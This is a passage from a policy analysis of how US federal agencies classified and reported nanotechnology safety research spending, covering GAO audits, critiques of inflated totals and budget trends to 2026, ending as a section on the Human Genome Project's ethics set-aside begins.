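Maynard's annex includes research on implants for bones and teeth, gene delivery for brain tumours, and a refrigeration technology that uses magnetic nanoparticles. NIH counted 18 projects as environmental, health and safety research in its budget figures, and the strategy listed dozens more NIH projects, many of them about cancer.

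It is not clear how officials got from this list to $68 million. They cannot have added up the whole budgets. The magnetic field laboratory had $28.6 million a year, six large cancer programmes had about $22.1 million in total, and the projects in Maynard's top two grades had $28.9 million. That makes nearly $80 million, before counting more than a hundred other projects. Officials either counted only part of the larger budgets or left some projects out of the sum, and the list had no amounts to show which.

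Maynard told the House committee that all 246 projects had some relevance to safety and that officials were right to include them in the list. But he called the total, which the strategy cited as money focused on EHS research, "highly misleading" because nobody had graded the projects or published their budgets. Rejeski had already called the total an inflated estimate in February.

The 2006 figures were already fairly old when Maynard (2008) noted, in an 18 April blog post titled *U.S. nanotechnology risk research funding*, that 2006 was apparently still the only year with complete figures.

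### The comparison with Europe

In its 2008 press release, *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, the Project compared $13 million of highly relevant American research with nearly $24 million in Europe. It said its analysis showed a "substantial over-inflation" of the American government's figures.

The European estimate was $23.6 million for calendar 2006. It came from a list of projects on health and environmental effects, which the European Commission published that January. The European Union's central budget supplied $12.6 million, and nine countries, including Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, supplied the rest.

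The headline used the lower of the Project's two American figures. If the United States spent $20.4 million, as the Project's fuller inventory found, Europe spent about 16 percent more, which is a small difference for such rough estimates. The Project could have defended comparing $13 million with $24 million because both came from official lists. But it knew that the American list omitted more than a third of the spending on highly relevant research, and the testimony does not mention a similar check of the European list. It is also odd to conclude that research did not take place because officials failed to list it.

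The press release also compared the $13 million with the government's $37.7 million, which came from the agencies' budget reports rather than the strategy. The two figures cover different lists of projects, so the $13 million is not the part of the $37.7 million that remained after review, although a reader of the press release could easily have thought so.

### Research that the total left out

The government could fairly say that its figure missed some research on risk. The clearest case is FDA, which has no research budget and did not generally track its spending on nanotechnology. From 2004 to 2007 it used operating funds to pay for 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials in the products it regulates. One studied whether the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin, and another looked at how the immune system responds to nanoparticles in medicines. GAO explains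 that the NNI total left these projects out because officials did not consider FDA a research agency. The projects seem to fully satisfy the primary-purpose rule, so leaving them out made the total too low, but there is no dollar figure to show by how much.

The total also left out NIH's work on drug delivery and NIST's work on measurement, but this is harder to call an error because the rule is meant to exclude such work. The projects in Maynard's "substantial" grade give a rough idea of how much research of this type there was. They came to about $16 million on the strategy's list and $17 million in his full inventory, although some of this was NSF money that may already have been in the $37.7 million.

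In a letter that GAO printed with its report, John Marburger, director of the White House science office, agreed that some projects in the total were not mainly about risk. But he wrote that the crosscut was "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that basic research is difficult to sort by its relevance to safety. This is a good answer to the Project about NSF's basic science, but a weaker answer to GAO, because a project to filter polluted water clearly falls outside a rule about the risks of nanotechnology.

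### Was the total inflated?

The table shows each count as a share of the roughly $1.3 billion that agencies spent on nanotechnology in 2006. With GAO's unrounded total of $1,351 million, the reported share would be 2.8 percent rather than 2.9 percent.

| Count for 2006 | Spending | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the strategy's list (Maynard) | $13m | 1.0% |
| Highly relevant projects in the Project's full inventory (Maynard) | $20.4m | 1.6% |
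| Reported total minus the projects that GAO rejected | $31.2m | 2.4% |
| Reported total | $37.7m | 2.9% |
| High and substantial grades in the full inventory (Maynard) | $37.8m | 2.9% |
| Total in the government's 2008 strategy | $68m | 5.2% |

The $68 million figure is inflated if it means money for research on risk. It is more than twice what GAO's reading would support, and it comes from a list that includes magnet research and dental implants. It would have been defensible as a rough estimate of spending on work that might be useful to safety researchers, but the strategy does not seem to have presented it that way.

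The $37.7 million was also inflated, by about 21 percent on GAO's reading. The criticism is fair but modest, since correcting the figure lowers the safety share by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of the error came from one agency, and FDA's missing projects would offset some of it. The Project's similar total of $37.8 million does not support the reported figure, because it includes $17 million of research that was mainly about something else.

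The much stronger claim, that the government had reported almost three times what it spent, relies on the $13 million figure. That figure leaves out research the Project already knew about, has no printed amounts for a number of the projects it includes, and may count only one year of grants that agencies had funded for three. The Project's $20.4 million is a better low estimate. Whether the true total was closer to that or to $31.2 million depends mostly on how one counts NSF's basic research. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how much scientists were learning about the behaviour of nanomaterials in soil, water and cells. The lower figure is the better guide to spending on questions a regulator was already asking, such as whether a given particle is toxic to the workers who handle it.

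None of the counts supports the argument that safety research was well funded. Maynard pointed out in the press release that the share was below 3 percent by both the government's figure and his own, so critics who thought that too little could have made their case without disputing the $37.7 million.

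## Why did the counting errors persist?

GAO thought the errors in the 2006 figures could be fixed simply by telling agencies more clearly what to count. In March 2008 it recommended that the director of the White House science office issue better guidance on reporting safety research, in consultation with OMB and the office that provides the NNI's administrative support. No new guidance followed. When GAO's auditors repeated the exercise for fiscal 2010, they questioned about the same proportion of the money reported as safety research, which had more than doubled.

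### The science office's reply

In his letter to GAO, John Marburger accepted most of the findings but not the remedy. He argued that agencies already had extensive guidance on safety research, perhaps more than for any other subject of federal research, and he wanted to keep relying on programme managers' judgement. He also pointed out that GAO had found the agencies' coordination effective, so small differences in reporting could not be doing it much harm. He promised only to discuss agencies' responses to the existing guidance at future meetings of the coordinating subcommittee.

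His point about coordination has some merit. Officials who meet regularly know about one another's projects, and they do not need an accurate total to avoid paying for the same toxicity study twice. But members of Congress also use the total, and a committee member who wants to know whether 3 percent is enough has much less information than those officials.

The claim about extensive guidance is harder to defend. According to GAO, the only written guidance in February 2012 was the category definitions in Circular A-11, OMB's manual for preparing budgets. The circular defined the safety category in one sentence, much like the primary-purpose rule. It did not explain how to decide whether a project was "primarily" about risk, or where to put clean-up projects, which had been the main problem in 2006.

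The interagency working group on health and environmental implications regularly had reporting on its agenda while it prepared a new research strategy, published in 2011. But OMB collected the figures for that strategy through a separate data call, and told agencies not to limit their answers to research whose primary purpose was to understand risk. The group was therefore discussing a looser definition than the one agencies were supposed to use in the annual budget tables. Having two definitions probably made accurate reporting harder for staff who had to respond to the data call and fill in the tables.

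In December 2008, GAO's website still listed its recommendation as "In process". GAO later marked it "Closed – Not Implemented", explaining that its review had found no new guidance.

### The audit of fiscal 2010

For the second audit, GAO examined the five agencies from the 2006 audit plus FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Together, the seven agencies provided 93 percent of the reported safety funding in 2010. They listed 236 projects worth $91.4 million. The auditors reviewed these much as they had reviewed the 2006 projects, and for 43 of them, worth $15.5 million, they could not establish that the research was mainly about risk.

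| Agency | Projects reported | Money reported | Projects not clearly about risk | Money not clearly about risk | Share of the agency's safety money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 49 | $27.1m | 20 | $10.0m | 37% |
| NIH | 58 | $27.7m | 3 | $1.3m | 5% |
| EPA | 32 | $17.6m | 3 | $0.8m | 5% |
| NIOSH | 49 | $9.8m | 2 | $0.1m | 1% |
| FDA | 29 | $5.3m | 9 | $1.5m | 28% |
| NIST | 11 | $3.4m | 6 | $1.8m | 53% |
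| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 8 | $0.5m | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Total | 236 | $91.4m | 43 | $15.5m | 17% |

In 2008 the auditors rejected 22 projects. This time they called the classification inherently subjective and rejected nothing outright, so the 43 projects they counted were ones whose purpose was unclear. A project could fail this test more easily, and the audit also covered two new agencies. For the five agencies in both audits, the doubtful share of the money was 18 percent in 2006 and 16 percent in 2010, so reporting may have improved, but only slightly.

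The auditors rejected 30 percent of the money NSF reported as safety research for 2006, and they questioned 37 percent for 2010. They accepted both of the projects NIST reported for 2006 but questioned more than half of its 11 projects for 2010.

### The corrected share

The published EHS total for 2010 was $90.2 million, or 4.7 percent of the roughly $1.9 billion for all nanotechnology research. Without the doubtful $15.5 million, it would be $74.7 million, or about 3.9 percent.

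This calculation is rough because the $15.5 million and the $90.2 million come from different data. The agencies gave the auditors new project lists, and the totals from four of the seven agencies differed from those they had published. The published figure also includes $6.3 million from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture, which the auditors did not check. If none of that money went to research on risk, the share would be 3.6 percent. But some of the 43 doubtful projects probably were mainly about risk, and if half of the doubtful money belonged in the total, the share would be 4.3 percent. The $1.9 billion is also rounded, which could move the result by a tenth of a point either way.

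GAO also did not check how much money each project received or search NIH's other projects for safety research that the agency had missed. The correction therefore covers only projects that were counted in the total and perhaps should not have been.

A similar correction for 2006 lowered the share from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. Correcting the errors therefore reduces the published rise in the safety share over those four years from 1.8 points to 1.5.

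### How agencies decided what to count

NSF officials told GAO that they counted a project if it had some relevance to environmental, health and safety questions, whether or not risk was its main subject. NSF's director had described the agency's figure in much the same way in 2006, so this was probably settled practice rather than a series of mistakes. As a result, the 2010 total included up to $10 million that the definition should have excluded.

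Across the seven agencies, the doubtful projects included work on cleaning up contamination, detecting chemical hazards and germs, and medical imaging. These are applications, and one sentence of clearer guidance could have ruled them out. The drug projects were harder to classify. Some agencies had counted studies of medicines that use nanotechnology, and the auditors could not tell how much of this research tested whether the drugs were safe and how much tested whether they worked. The Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of FDA and NIH, commented that the law requires safety and effectiveness to be evaluated in relation to each other. Patients may accept severe side effects from a drug that shrinks tumours but not from one that relieves headaches, so it makes sense to study safety and effectiveness together. The agency must still decide how much of the cost to count as safety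 research.

Measurement projects were also hard to classify, because better ways to measure nanoparticles help both toxicologists and manufacturers. Agencies used different criteria to choose between the safety category and the category for instruments and standards. This probably explains most of the doubtful projects at NIST, whose job is measurement. NIST had complained in 2008 that the safety category left out much of its useful work, and it may have responded by interpreting the category more broadly.

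NIOSH and FDA did not sort their projects. NIOSH reported all of its nanotechnology research as EHS research, and FDA did the same with all the nanotechnology research that supports its regulatory decisions, because officials thought that each agency's mission matched the category. This saves time, and at NIOSH it caused only small errors, since the auditors accepted 47 of its 49 projects. But NIOSH's mission also includes using nanotechnology to solve workplace problems, for example with the gas sensors that the auditors had rejected in 2006. FDA's mission is a poorer match because the agency must also judge whether medicines work, and the auditors had doubts about nine of its 29 projects.

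### Projects that were only partly about risk

In 2012 agencies still had no guidance on apportioning, so they had made their own rules.

| Agency | What it did when only part of a project concerned nanotechnology risk |
|---|---|
| NSF and NIST | Reported the part that programme staff judged to be EHS research |
| NIH | Put a single project entirely in one category, but could put the subprojects of a large grant in different ones |
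| NIOSH | Separated nanotechnology from other research, then reported all the nanotechnology as EHS research |
| FDA | Reported all of its regulatory research on nanotechnology as EHS research |

NIH's rule came from two policies. Its own policy forbade staff to split a project among categories, and NNI policy required the categories to add up to the agency's total for nanotechnology. Staff therefore had to count each project in full under exactly one category.

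Suppose researchers spend $400,000 of a $1 million project on testing whether a nanoparticle is toxic and $600,000 on using it to deliver a drug. NSF would report $400,000 of safety research. NIH would probably report none, because the project's main aim is to develop a treatment. If the amounts were reversed, NSF would report $600,000 and NIH the full $1 million. NIH's rule can therefore overstate or understate how much safety research was done.

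NIH's practice fits the primary-purpose rule better. When NSF counts two fifths of a project that is mainly about drug delivery, it includes funding that the rule would leave out. But NSF's figure is the better measure of effort if its staff choose the right fraction, and nobody outside NSF knows whether they did. For the 18 NSF projects and two NIST projects with divided funding, the auditors checked only whether at least some of the work was mainly about risk, and they accepted the agencies' dollar amounts without checking them. The $17.1 million figure for NSF research that passed the audit is therefore less certain than it looks.

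NIH had another source of error. It funds more than 50,000 projects a year and uses a keyword search to find its nanotechnology safety research. Officials defended the search as consistent and repeatable. The auditors found one subproject, worth $35,044, that the search had missed because its description lacked the right keywords. They also found two large grants in which NIH had counted subprojects unrelated to nanotechnology. The amounts are tiny, but the auditors looked only at projects NIH had already counted, so they had little chance of finding others the search had missed.

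### Which money, and in which year

The published tables listed "actual agency investments" without identifying the stage of the budget process the figures came from. OMB officials believed that agencies were reporting budget authority, but officials at the seven agencies told GAO that they had generally reported obligations. OMB had not specified which to report in its data calls for 2007 to 2009, and it first asked for budget authority when it collected the 2010 figures.

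Mixing obligations with budget authority made FDA's safety research appear to grow when it had fallen. The agency reported $6.5 million of obligations for 2009 but $7.3 million of budget authority for 2010, an apparent increase of 12 percent, because it did not yet have its 2010 obligations. It later gave the auditors that figure, which was $5.3 million, 18 percent less than in 2009. At EPA the same switch made a difference of only $0.5 million, in the opposite direction.

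Agencies also did not correct the tables once they had better figures. OMB asked for the 2010 data earlier than usual, so NIOSH sent an estimate. NIOSH supplied an accurate figure in a second data call later that year, but the NNI's website still showed the estimate in February 2012. The published figure is $8.5 million, and NIOSH gave the auditors $9.8 million.

The money from the 2009 economic stimulus law caused larger gaps. The published tables for 2009 showed it separately, including $12 million for EHS research. For 2010, OMB did not ask for it. NSF included its $17.7 million of stimulus money anyway, all of it for research facilities. NIH left out $76.1 million, of which $8 million was for EHS research, and NIST left out $37.4 million. The tables counted NIST's missing money under 2009 because the agency had estimated that it would commit $43.4 million of stimulus funds to nanotechnology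 that year. It committed $6 million in 2009 and the rest in 2010.

### How missing agencies became growth

FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had no figures in the published tables before 2009, although FDA had funded nanomaterial studies since 2004. When the two agencies began to report, spending that had been missing from the tables appeared to be new. Together they reported $7.8 million in 2010, or 15 percent of the increase in the EHS total since 2006.

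The addition of new agencies to the tables exaggerated spending growth most in 2009. Excluding stimulus money, reported EHS spending rose from $67.9 million in 2008 to $74.5 million in 2009. Spending by the agencies that reported in both years went from $67.9 million to $67.8 million, so the entire increase came from the two agencies that had just joined the tables. Inflation also made growth over the longer period look larger. The 2006 total of $37.7 million was worth $43.3 million in 2010 prices, so spending rose by 108 percent after adjusting for inflation, compared with 139 percent before.

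### Did the errors make the total too high or too low?

Most of the attention went to practices that raised the published EHS total, but several others lowered it. The table shows the effect of each practice on the 2010 total, based on a comparison of the published figures with those the agencies gave the auditors. The amounts in the first two rows assume that none of the doubtful projects belonged in the total.

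| Practice | Where | Effect on the published total |
|---|---|---|
| Counting any research with some relevance to risk | NSF | Raised it by up to $10.0m |
| Counting all of an agency's nanotechnology research | FDA and NIOSH | Raised it by up to $1.6m |
| Putting each single project in one category | NIH | Could raise or lower it |
| Reporting budget authority instead of obligations | FDA and EPA | Raised it by $2.0m at FDA, lowered it by $0.5m at EPA |
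| Leaving an early estimate in place | NIOSH | Lowered it by $1.3m |
| Leaving out stimulus money | NIH | Lowered it by about $8m |
| Leaving out two agencies before 2009 | FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission | No effect on 2010, but earlier totals were too low |

NIOSH also left out the cost of shared services and facilities, because it could not easily assign parts of them to a category. That lowered the total by an unknown amount.

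The errors partly cancel out. The auditors' figures are obligations, and they include NIH's stimulus money. Adding the $76.0 million that passed the audit to the unchecked $6.3 million from the other three departments gives $82.3 million, about $8 million less than the published total. The missing stimulus money also belongs in the total for all nanotechnology, which raises that total to about $2.01 billion and makes the safety share 4.1 percent. The published 4.7 percent was too high by 0.6 of a percentage point if the stimulus money is included, and by 0.8 if it is not.

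The counting errors probably persisted because accurate reporting was nobody's main job. Programme managers would have had to do the extra sorting, OMB analysts saw only totals, and the White House science office did not think better figures would change any decision. Deliberate inflation is a less likely explanation. Agencies that wanted to look more concerned about safety had a reason to count broadly, and NSF's practice had that effect, but an agency trying to look generous would hardly have left out $8 million of real safety research, as NIH did.

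### The recommendations of 2012

In 2012, GAO repeated its request for better reporting guidance. It also asked the science office to coordinate agencies' work on setting performance measures, targets and deadlines for the research needs in the NNI's safety strategy, and on estimating the cost of meeting those needs. The science office and the agencies neither agreed nor disagreed. An official at the NNI's coordination office had already told the auditors that the office did not analyse such costs because it did not control member agencies' money.

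Both new recommendations ended as "Closed – Not Implemented", according to GAO. In June 2016 an NNI official confirmed that there were no public performance measures with targets and deadlines, apart from what was in the 2011 strategic plan and a 2014 progress document. There was also no estimate of what the research needs would cost. The official could offer only the President's budget, which lists what each agency says it has spent on safety each year.

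## Did the separate category change what was spent?

Reported spending on nanotechnology safety rose from $38 million in 2006 to $102 million in 2014, then fell to about half that by 2023. Agencies published a safety figure throughout, so publishing one cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall. The category probably helped people outside government argue for more money in the early years, but it gave them no way to prevent the later decline.

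### The figures since 2006

The table gives spending for selected years as agencies published it, so it includes the errors that GAO found in 2006 and 2010. The figures for 2014 to 2016 come from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2016 budget, and those for 2023 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024). The last three rows come from the Council's supplement to the 2026 budget, the newest edition that the National Nanotechnology Initiative lists.

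| Fiscal year | Safety figure | All nanotechnology | Safety share | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7m | $1,351m | 2.8% | EHS, a line within "societal dimensions" |
| 2009, without stimulus money | $74.5m | about $1,700m | 4.4% | EHS, a component area of its own |
| 2010 | $90.2m | about $1,900m | 4.7% | The same |
| 2014 | $102.1m | $1,574m | 6.5% | EHS, one of five areas |
| 2015, estimate | $98.9m | $1,488m | 6.6% | The same |
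| 2016, request | about $105m | $1,495m | 7% | The same |
| 2023 | $52.9m | $2,162m | 2.4% | Responsible development |
| 2024 | $53.9m | $2,248m | 2.4% | The same |
| 2025, estimate | $49.1m | $2,122m | 2.3% | The same |
| 2026, request | $15.5m | $1,449m | 1.1% | The same |

Up to 2010, the share rose because safety spending grew much faster than the total. After 2010, it rose mostly because other research was cut. From 2010 to 2014, safety spending grew by only 13 percent, while the total shrank by about a sixth. If the total had stayed at $1.9 billion, the share in 2014 would have been 5.4 percent.

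After 2014 the total grew again and the safety figure fell. The fall in the safety figure reduced safety's share of the total more than the growth in the total did. If the total had stayed at its 2014 level, the share in 2024 would still have been only 3.4 percent.

### What the heading covered

EHS research became a separate component area in the 2009 budget tables. Officials changed the areas again with the 2015 budget and applied the new scheme to spending from 2013 onwards. The National Nanotechnology Initiative described this as a change in how it tabulated the money, not in what the initiative covered. The five areas were now foundational research, applications, infrastructure, EHS, and "signature initiatives", which covered joint projects on solar energy, manufacturing, electronics, data and sensors.

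According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, EHS was the only area directly comparable with earlier years. But the new scheme made the size of the safety effort harder to state, because some of the signature initiatives included work on safety. The EHS area accounted for 7 percent of the 2016 request, but that year's supplement put safety research at "over 10%" by including relevant topics in those initiatives. To reach 10 percent, officials must have counted at least $45 million from the signature initiatives, or nearly a fifth of their budget. The sensors initiative covered instruments that detect nanomaterials, which safety researchers need, but also sensors that use nanotechnology to detect anything else. The 10 percent figure therefore has the same weakness as the $68 million that officials published for 2006, since it includes research that is useful to safety along with research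 about safety.

The EHS area disappeared after the initiative's 2021 strategic plan. Its successor, "responsible development", is one of five areas that officials matched to the goals in that plan. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions* puts three kinds of work under this heading:

- research to understand nanotechnology's possible effects on health, safety and the environment, and to assess, manage and reduce the risks
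- research on the wider consequences for society, including social, economic, ethical and legal questions
- research integrity, safety and reproducibility

This partly restored the 2004 scheme, in which "societal dimensions" combined EHS research with ethical and legal questions, although education now has its own heading. The tables no longer list EHS research separately, so no current figure corresponds exactly to the share that GAO audited twice.

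The research under the heading has changed too. The National Science and Technology Council describes "incidental" nanomaterials as an area of emphasis for 2025 and 2026. These are tiny particles made unintentionally, such as fragments of plastic waste, emissions from 3D printers and smoke from wildfires. NIH paid for a study of the wildfire smoke that reached New York and New Jersey in 2023, and NSF paid for work on fly ash from fires in Los Angeles. Neither hazard comes from nanotechnology, so it is hard to see why agencies would count this research under the published definition, which refers to the impacts "of nanotechnology". In 2006, when this kind of work mostly concerned welding fumes, Maynard left it out of his "highly relevant" grade.

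There is a good scientific reason for the shift. Researchers at NIOSH took a method for examining carbon nanotubes and adapted it to identify plastic particles in samples of human brain, kidney and liver. Safety research on one material thus produced tools for studying another that many more people are exposed to. But the supplement does not break down the $53.9 million for 2024 by topic, so the share for smoke and plastics could be large or small. The Council also lists the detection and removal of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as work that these investments support. That sounds much like the clean-up research that GAO's auditors rejected in 2008.

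### What can still be compared

The newer heading covers more than the old one, so its total should be an upper limit on EHS research spending. If so, that spending fell by at least 47 percent in cash terms between 2014 and 2024. But agencies may have moved safety research to other headings, and one agency clearly did.

| Agency | 2006 | 2014 | 2024 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $21.0m | $21.5m | $13.5m | $3.2m |
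| NIH | $5.2m | $22.0m | $19.1m | $8.2m |
| NIOSH | $3.8m | $11.0m | $10.5m | $0 |
| EPA | $3.7m | $15.5m | $4.3m | $2.8m |
| NIST | $2.4m | $5.1m | $2.8m | $0 |
| FDA | not in the total | $9.3m | $1.7m | $1.3m |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | not in the total | $2.0m | under $0.1m | $0 |
| Others, mainly Defense in 2014 | $1.6m | $15.7m | $2.1m | $0 |
| Total | $37.7m | $102.1m | $53.9m | $15.5m |

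(The 2024 column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

FDA's reported safety spending fell by four fifths while its nanotechnology budget grew from $9.3 million to $12.4 million. In 2014 FDA reported its whole nanotechnology budget under EHS, the practice GAO had criticised two years earlier. By 2024 it was reporting most of the money under foundational research and applications. The newer method is probably more accurate, but the change makes the decline in safety spending look steeper than it was. If FDA had kept its 2014 method, the government's EHS total would have fallen by 37 percent.

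The figures for the Department of Defense, which the latest supplement calls the Department of War, are harder to interpret. The department reported $15.1 million of EHS research for 2014 but estimated only $3.1 million for 2015. The 2014 figure may have been unusually high, or the 2015 estimate may have been too low because the department often does not label research in its core programmes as nanotechnology until after funding it. Leaving the department out of both 2014 and 2024, and counting all of FDA's nanotechnology research in both years, reduces the fall between them to 27 percent. This estimate is cautious because it does not adjust for inflation or exclude the ethics and wildfire research in the 2024 total.

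EPA provides the clearest comparison. It put all its nanotechnology money under the safety heading in both periods, so it had no room to reclassify research between areas. Its spending fell by 72 percent between 2014 and 2024. Its request for 2026 is lower than what it spent in 2006, when the government had only just begun to count safety spending.

### What people asked for

A published share gave critics a baseline for their demands. Maynard called for $50 million a year of research targeted at the risks. That was 30 percent more than the $38.5 million the government planned for 2006, but nearly five times the $10.8 million of highly relevant research he counted for 2005. A member of Congress who accepted the official number could think the problem was nearly solved, which helps to explain why Maynard put so much effort into disputing it.

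By 2008 reported spending had reached $67.9 million, above the $50 million Maynard had demanded, but whether the government ever met his demand depends on which research counts. GAO's auditors did not question $74.7 million of the 2010 total. In 2006 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had counted about two thirds as much highly relevant research as GAO's corrected total. If the same ratio held in 2010, the government was spending about $49 million on the research Maynard had in mind, which is close to his target, though this is only a rough guess.

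Environmental and industry groups also asked for safety research to receive a fixed share of all nanotechnology research funding, such as 10 percent. In 2010, 10 percent would have been about $190 million, more than twice the reported safety spending, and in 2024 about $225 million, more than four times the reported amount. Companies had a reason to support this, since a safety scandal would have hurt their sales.

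Congress could have met the $50 million target once and kept safety spending at that level while the rest of the programme grew. Under a 10 percent rule, safety spending would have grown with the programme, but it would also have shrunk when Congress cut other nanotechnology research, even if the hazards were no less urgent.

### What the bills would have required

The 2003 law authorised funding only up to fiscal 2008, which gave Congress a chance to rewrite it. The main attempt, H.R. 5940, passed the House by 407 to 6 in June 2008 but never passed the Senate.

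The bill concentrated on planning and disclosure and did not set a minimum share for safety. It would have made an official in the White House science office responsible for the societal side of the programme, including safety, and required that official to lead the agencies in writing a research plan. The plan had to set near-term and long-term objectives, show how much each agency was spending on each one, and estimate the cost for the following three years. The bill also called for a public database of projects and their funding.

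These provisions closely match the complaints about the 2006 figures. With a database, Maynard and his colleagues would not have had to look up the budgets of 246 projects themselves. The cost estimates are much the same as those GAO asked for in 2012, which officials still had not produced in 2016. But the bill would have left one important gap, because an agency could have reported a shortfall against the plan every year without having to close it.

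Congress has not passed a full reauthorisation since. The Congressional Research Service reports that bills introduced in the 2009–10 and 2013–14 Congresses also failed, and that a 2015 proposal, part of a larger science bill, had not moved beyond a subcommittee by December 2015. Judging by the 2008 vote, legislators seem to have had few objections to the programme itself, and they could keep funding the research through annual appropriations without reauthorising the programme.

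In 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that the President work with Congress to end the 2003 Act or revise it substantially, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The Act requires officials to report spending by component area, so the safety figure would lose its legal basis if Congress ended the Act without a replacement. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress reauthorise the initiative as a "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", with the emphasis on laboratories and equipment.

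### The Research Council's figure

In its 2012 strategy for research on the safety of engineered nanomaterials, a National Research Council committee based its funding advice on the research it thought necessary. It recommended that federal agencies keep core funding for this work at about $120 million a year for five years, with modest additional sums for shared resources such as data systems, better instruments and standard samples of nanomaterials.

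The committee therefore thought the spending planned at the time was roughly adequate, provided that agencies sustained it and directed it to the right questions. This was a much smaller demand than 10 percent, but agencies still fell short. They reported $102.1 million for 2014, the second of the five years, and estimated $98.9 million for 2015. The 2023 figure was less than half the committee's recommendation.

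The committee also wanted the people who managed safety research to have separate authority from those who promoted nanotechnology. Neither a reporting category nor a fixed share of the budget would achieve this, because an agency can spend 10 percent of its budget on safety and still let managers whose main interest is new products choose the projects.

### Did the category cause the rise?

The published figures rose by $52.5 million from 2006 to 2010, but some of the increase came from changes in how spending was counted. With GAO's corrections, the total rose from $31.2 million in 2006 to $74.7 million in 2010. Leaving out the accepted research at FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had not reported in 2006, lowers the 2010 figure to about $68 million. Spending by the remaining agencies still roughly doubled after inflation. Some of this growth would have occurred anyway,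 because nanotechnology funding was rising generally. If safety research had only kept pace with total nanotechnology funding, the corrected figure would have reached about $44 million. The general rise in funding therefore leaves roughly $25 million a year unexplained.

The move to a separate component area is unlikely to explain the rise in reported safety spending, which had already grown by $30 million between 2006 and 2008, before the new area appeared in the budget tables for 2009. In 2009, spending by the agencies that had reported before was flat, apart from stimulus money. If the new status had persuaded managers to spend more, spending should have started to rise that year, although managers may have needed longer to change their plans.

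Publishing the figure at all is more likely to have affected spending. Agencies began publishing it for fiscal 2005 and 2006, just before the growth, and "3 percent" was cited in hearings, press releases and the Project's reports. But public concern came earlier and was part of the reason agencies agreed to separate reporting. That concern probably led to both the category and some of the spending, so it is difficult to say how much less the agencies would have spent if critics had had no figure to cite.

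The pattern of growth across agencies fits the critics' pressure quite well. Between 2006 and 2014, combined safety spending by EPA and NIOSH, the agencies Maynard had wanted to favour, rose from $7.5 million to $26.5 million, and their share of the safety total rose from 20 to 26 percent. NSF's safety spending was almost the same in both years. The category by itself would not explain this pattern, since every agency reported under it. The critics may have persuaded the agencies, or EPA and NIOSH may have increased their spending on their own because regulators had more questions to answer as nanomaterials came into use.

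The government's strategies for safety research may also have affected spending. The 2008 strategy came out in February, when fiscal 2008 was already under way, so it can explain little of the growth up to that year. It may have contributed to the $15.7 million rise between 2009 and 2010. The 2011 strategy came too late to affect that rise. The seven agencies that GAO had audited reported almost the same amount in 2014 as in 2010, $86.4 million against $83.9 million. The 2011 strategy may still have helped them protect safety research while Congress cut the wider programme.

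A later case makes the strategies look less important. In 2024 agencies finished a revision of the 2011 strategy after several years of work, and the safety figure stayed close to $50 million. A plan can help managers decide how to use money they already have, and it may strengthen the case for more, but agencies did not treat either plan as a commitment to spend.

The decline after 2014 is the strongest evidence against the idea that the category had much effect by itself. Agencies still published a safety figure every year, but the share fell from 6.5 to 2.4 percent. Less research may have been needed, which could partly explain the decline, because scientists had answered many of the early questions about buckyballs and nanotubes. But the Research Council's committee had expected steady funding to be necessary until at least about 2017, and officials have since found new hazards to study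 under the same heading. A simpler explanation is that fewer people were asking about the figure, and officials had always been free to let it fall.

### The 2026 request

The largest proposed cut is in the President's 2026 request, which includes $15.5 million for responsible development, 68 percent less than the 2025 estimate. The request for all nanotechnology research is 32 percent lower. The $15.5 million is also well below the 2006 figure of $37.7 million, even before adjusting for inflation, although the category now covers more.

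Only four agencies would have money for responsible development: NIH, NSF, EPA and FDA. NIOSH, whose scientists did the work on plastic particles in human tissue, would have no nanotechnology funding at all. The Department of War's nanotechnology budget would rise to $394 million, none of it for responsible development. EPA's research office was still working out its plans, and the supplement describes the agency's studies of engineered nanomaterials as past research. The National Science and Technology Council calls spending in this area "critical to maintaining public confidence" in the same document.

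The request shows the administration's priorities, but Congress decides what agencies receive, so actual spending may differ a good deal from the request. Each supplement usually reports actual spending from two years earlier. If that continues, the final figure for 2026 will appear in the supplement to the 2028 budget, too late for Congress to use in deciding the 2026 or 2027 appropriations.

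## How did the Human Genome Project's ethics set-aside work?

In October 1988, when he headed the genome programme at NIH, James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, promised a share of the Human Genome Project's budget to studies of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. According to the bioethics centre at the University of North Carolina, he set aside 3 to 5 percent on his own authority, in response to a reporter's question at a press conference on 1 October. No official ever promised a fixed share of nanotechnology money for safety.

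Watson's office had no budget of its own at the time. Elke Jordan, one of its first staff members, recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that Congress had given that year's genome money to a different part of NIH.

### Why Watson promised the money

Watson argued that genetic tests already caused ethical problems for doctors and patients, and that the public would associate those problems with the genome project whether or not it had caused them. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said.

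The history of genetics also made ethical questions hard to avoid. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, point to the eugenics movements that had inspired forced sterilisation in the United States and the Holocaust in Europe. People feared that insurers and employers would use genetic information to discriminate. The National Academy of Sciences and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had both discussed such questions in early reports on the project.

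The promise also helped politically. Many scientists thought the project would take money from better research, and they sent NIH so many complaint letters that Jordan's office drafted a standard reply. Members of the public, including some bioethicists, worried about designer babies. Jordan writes that Watson's announcement changed the discussion at once, because people who had been complaining began writing grant applications.

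Supporters of the project had reason to worry about public opinion. In *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan (1991) thought that fear of how others might use genetic information could still break the consensus behind the project, and he noted that no group concerned with a particular disease was lobbying for it. The 3 percent set-aside was cheap compared with that risk, amounting to less than $2 million of NIH's genome budget in 1990.

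### How the promise became a rule

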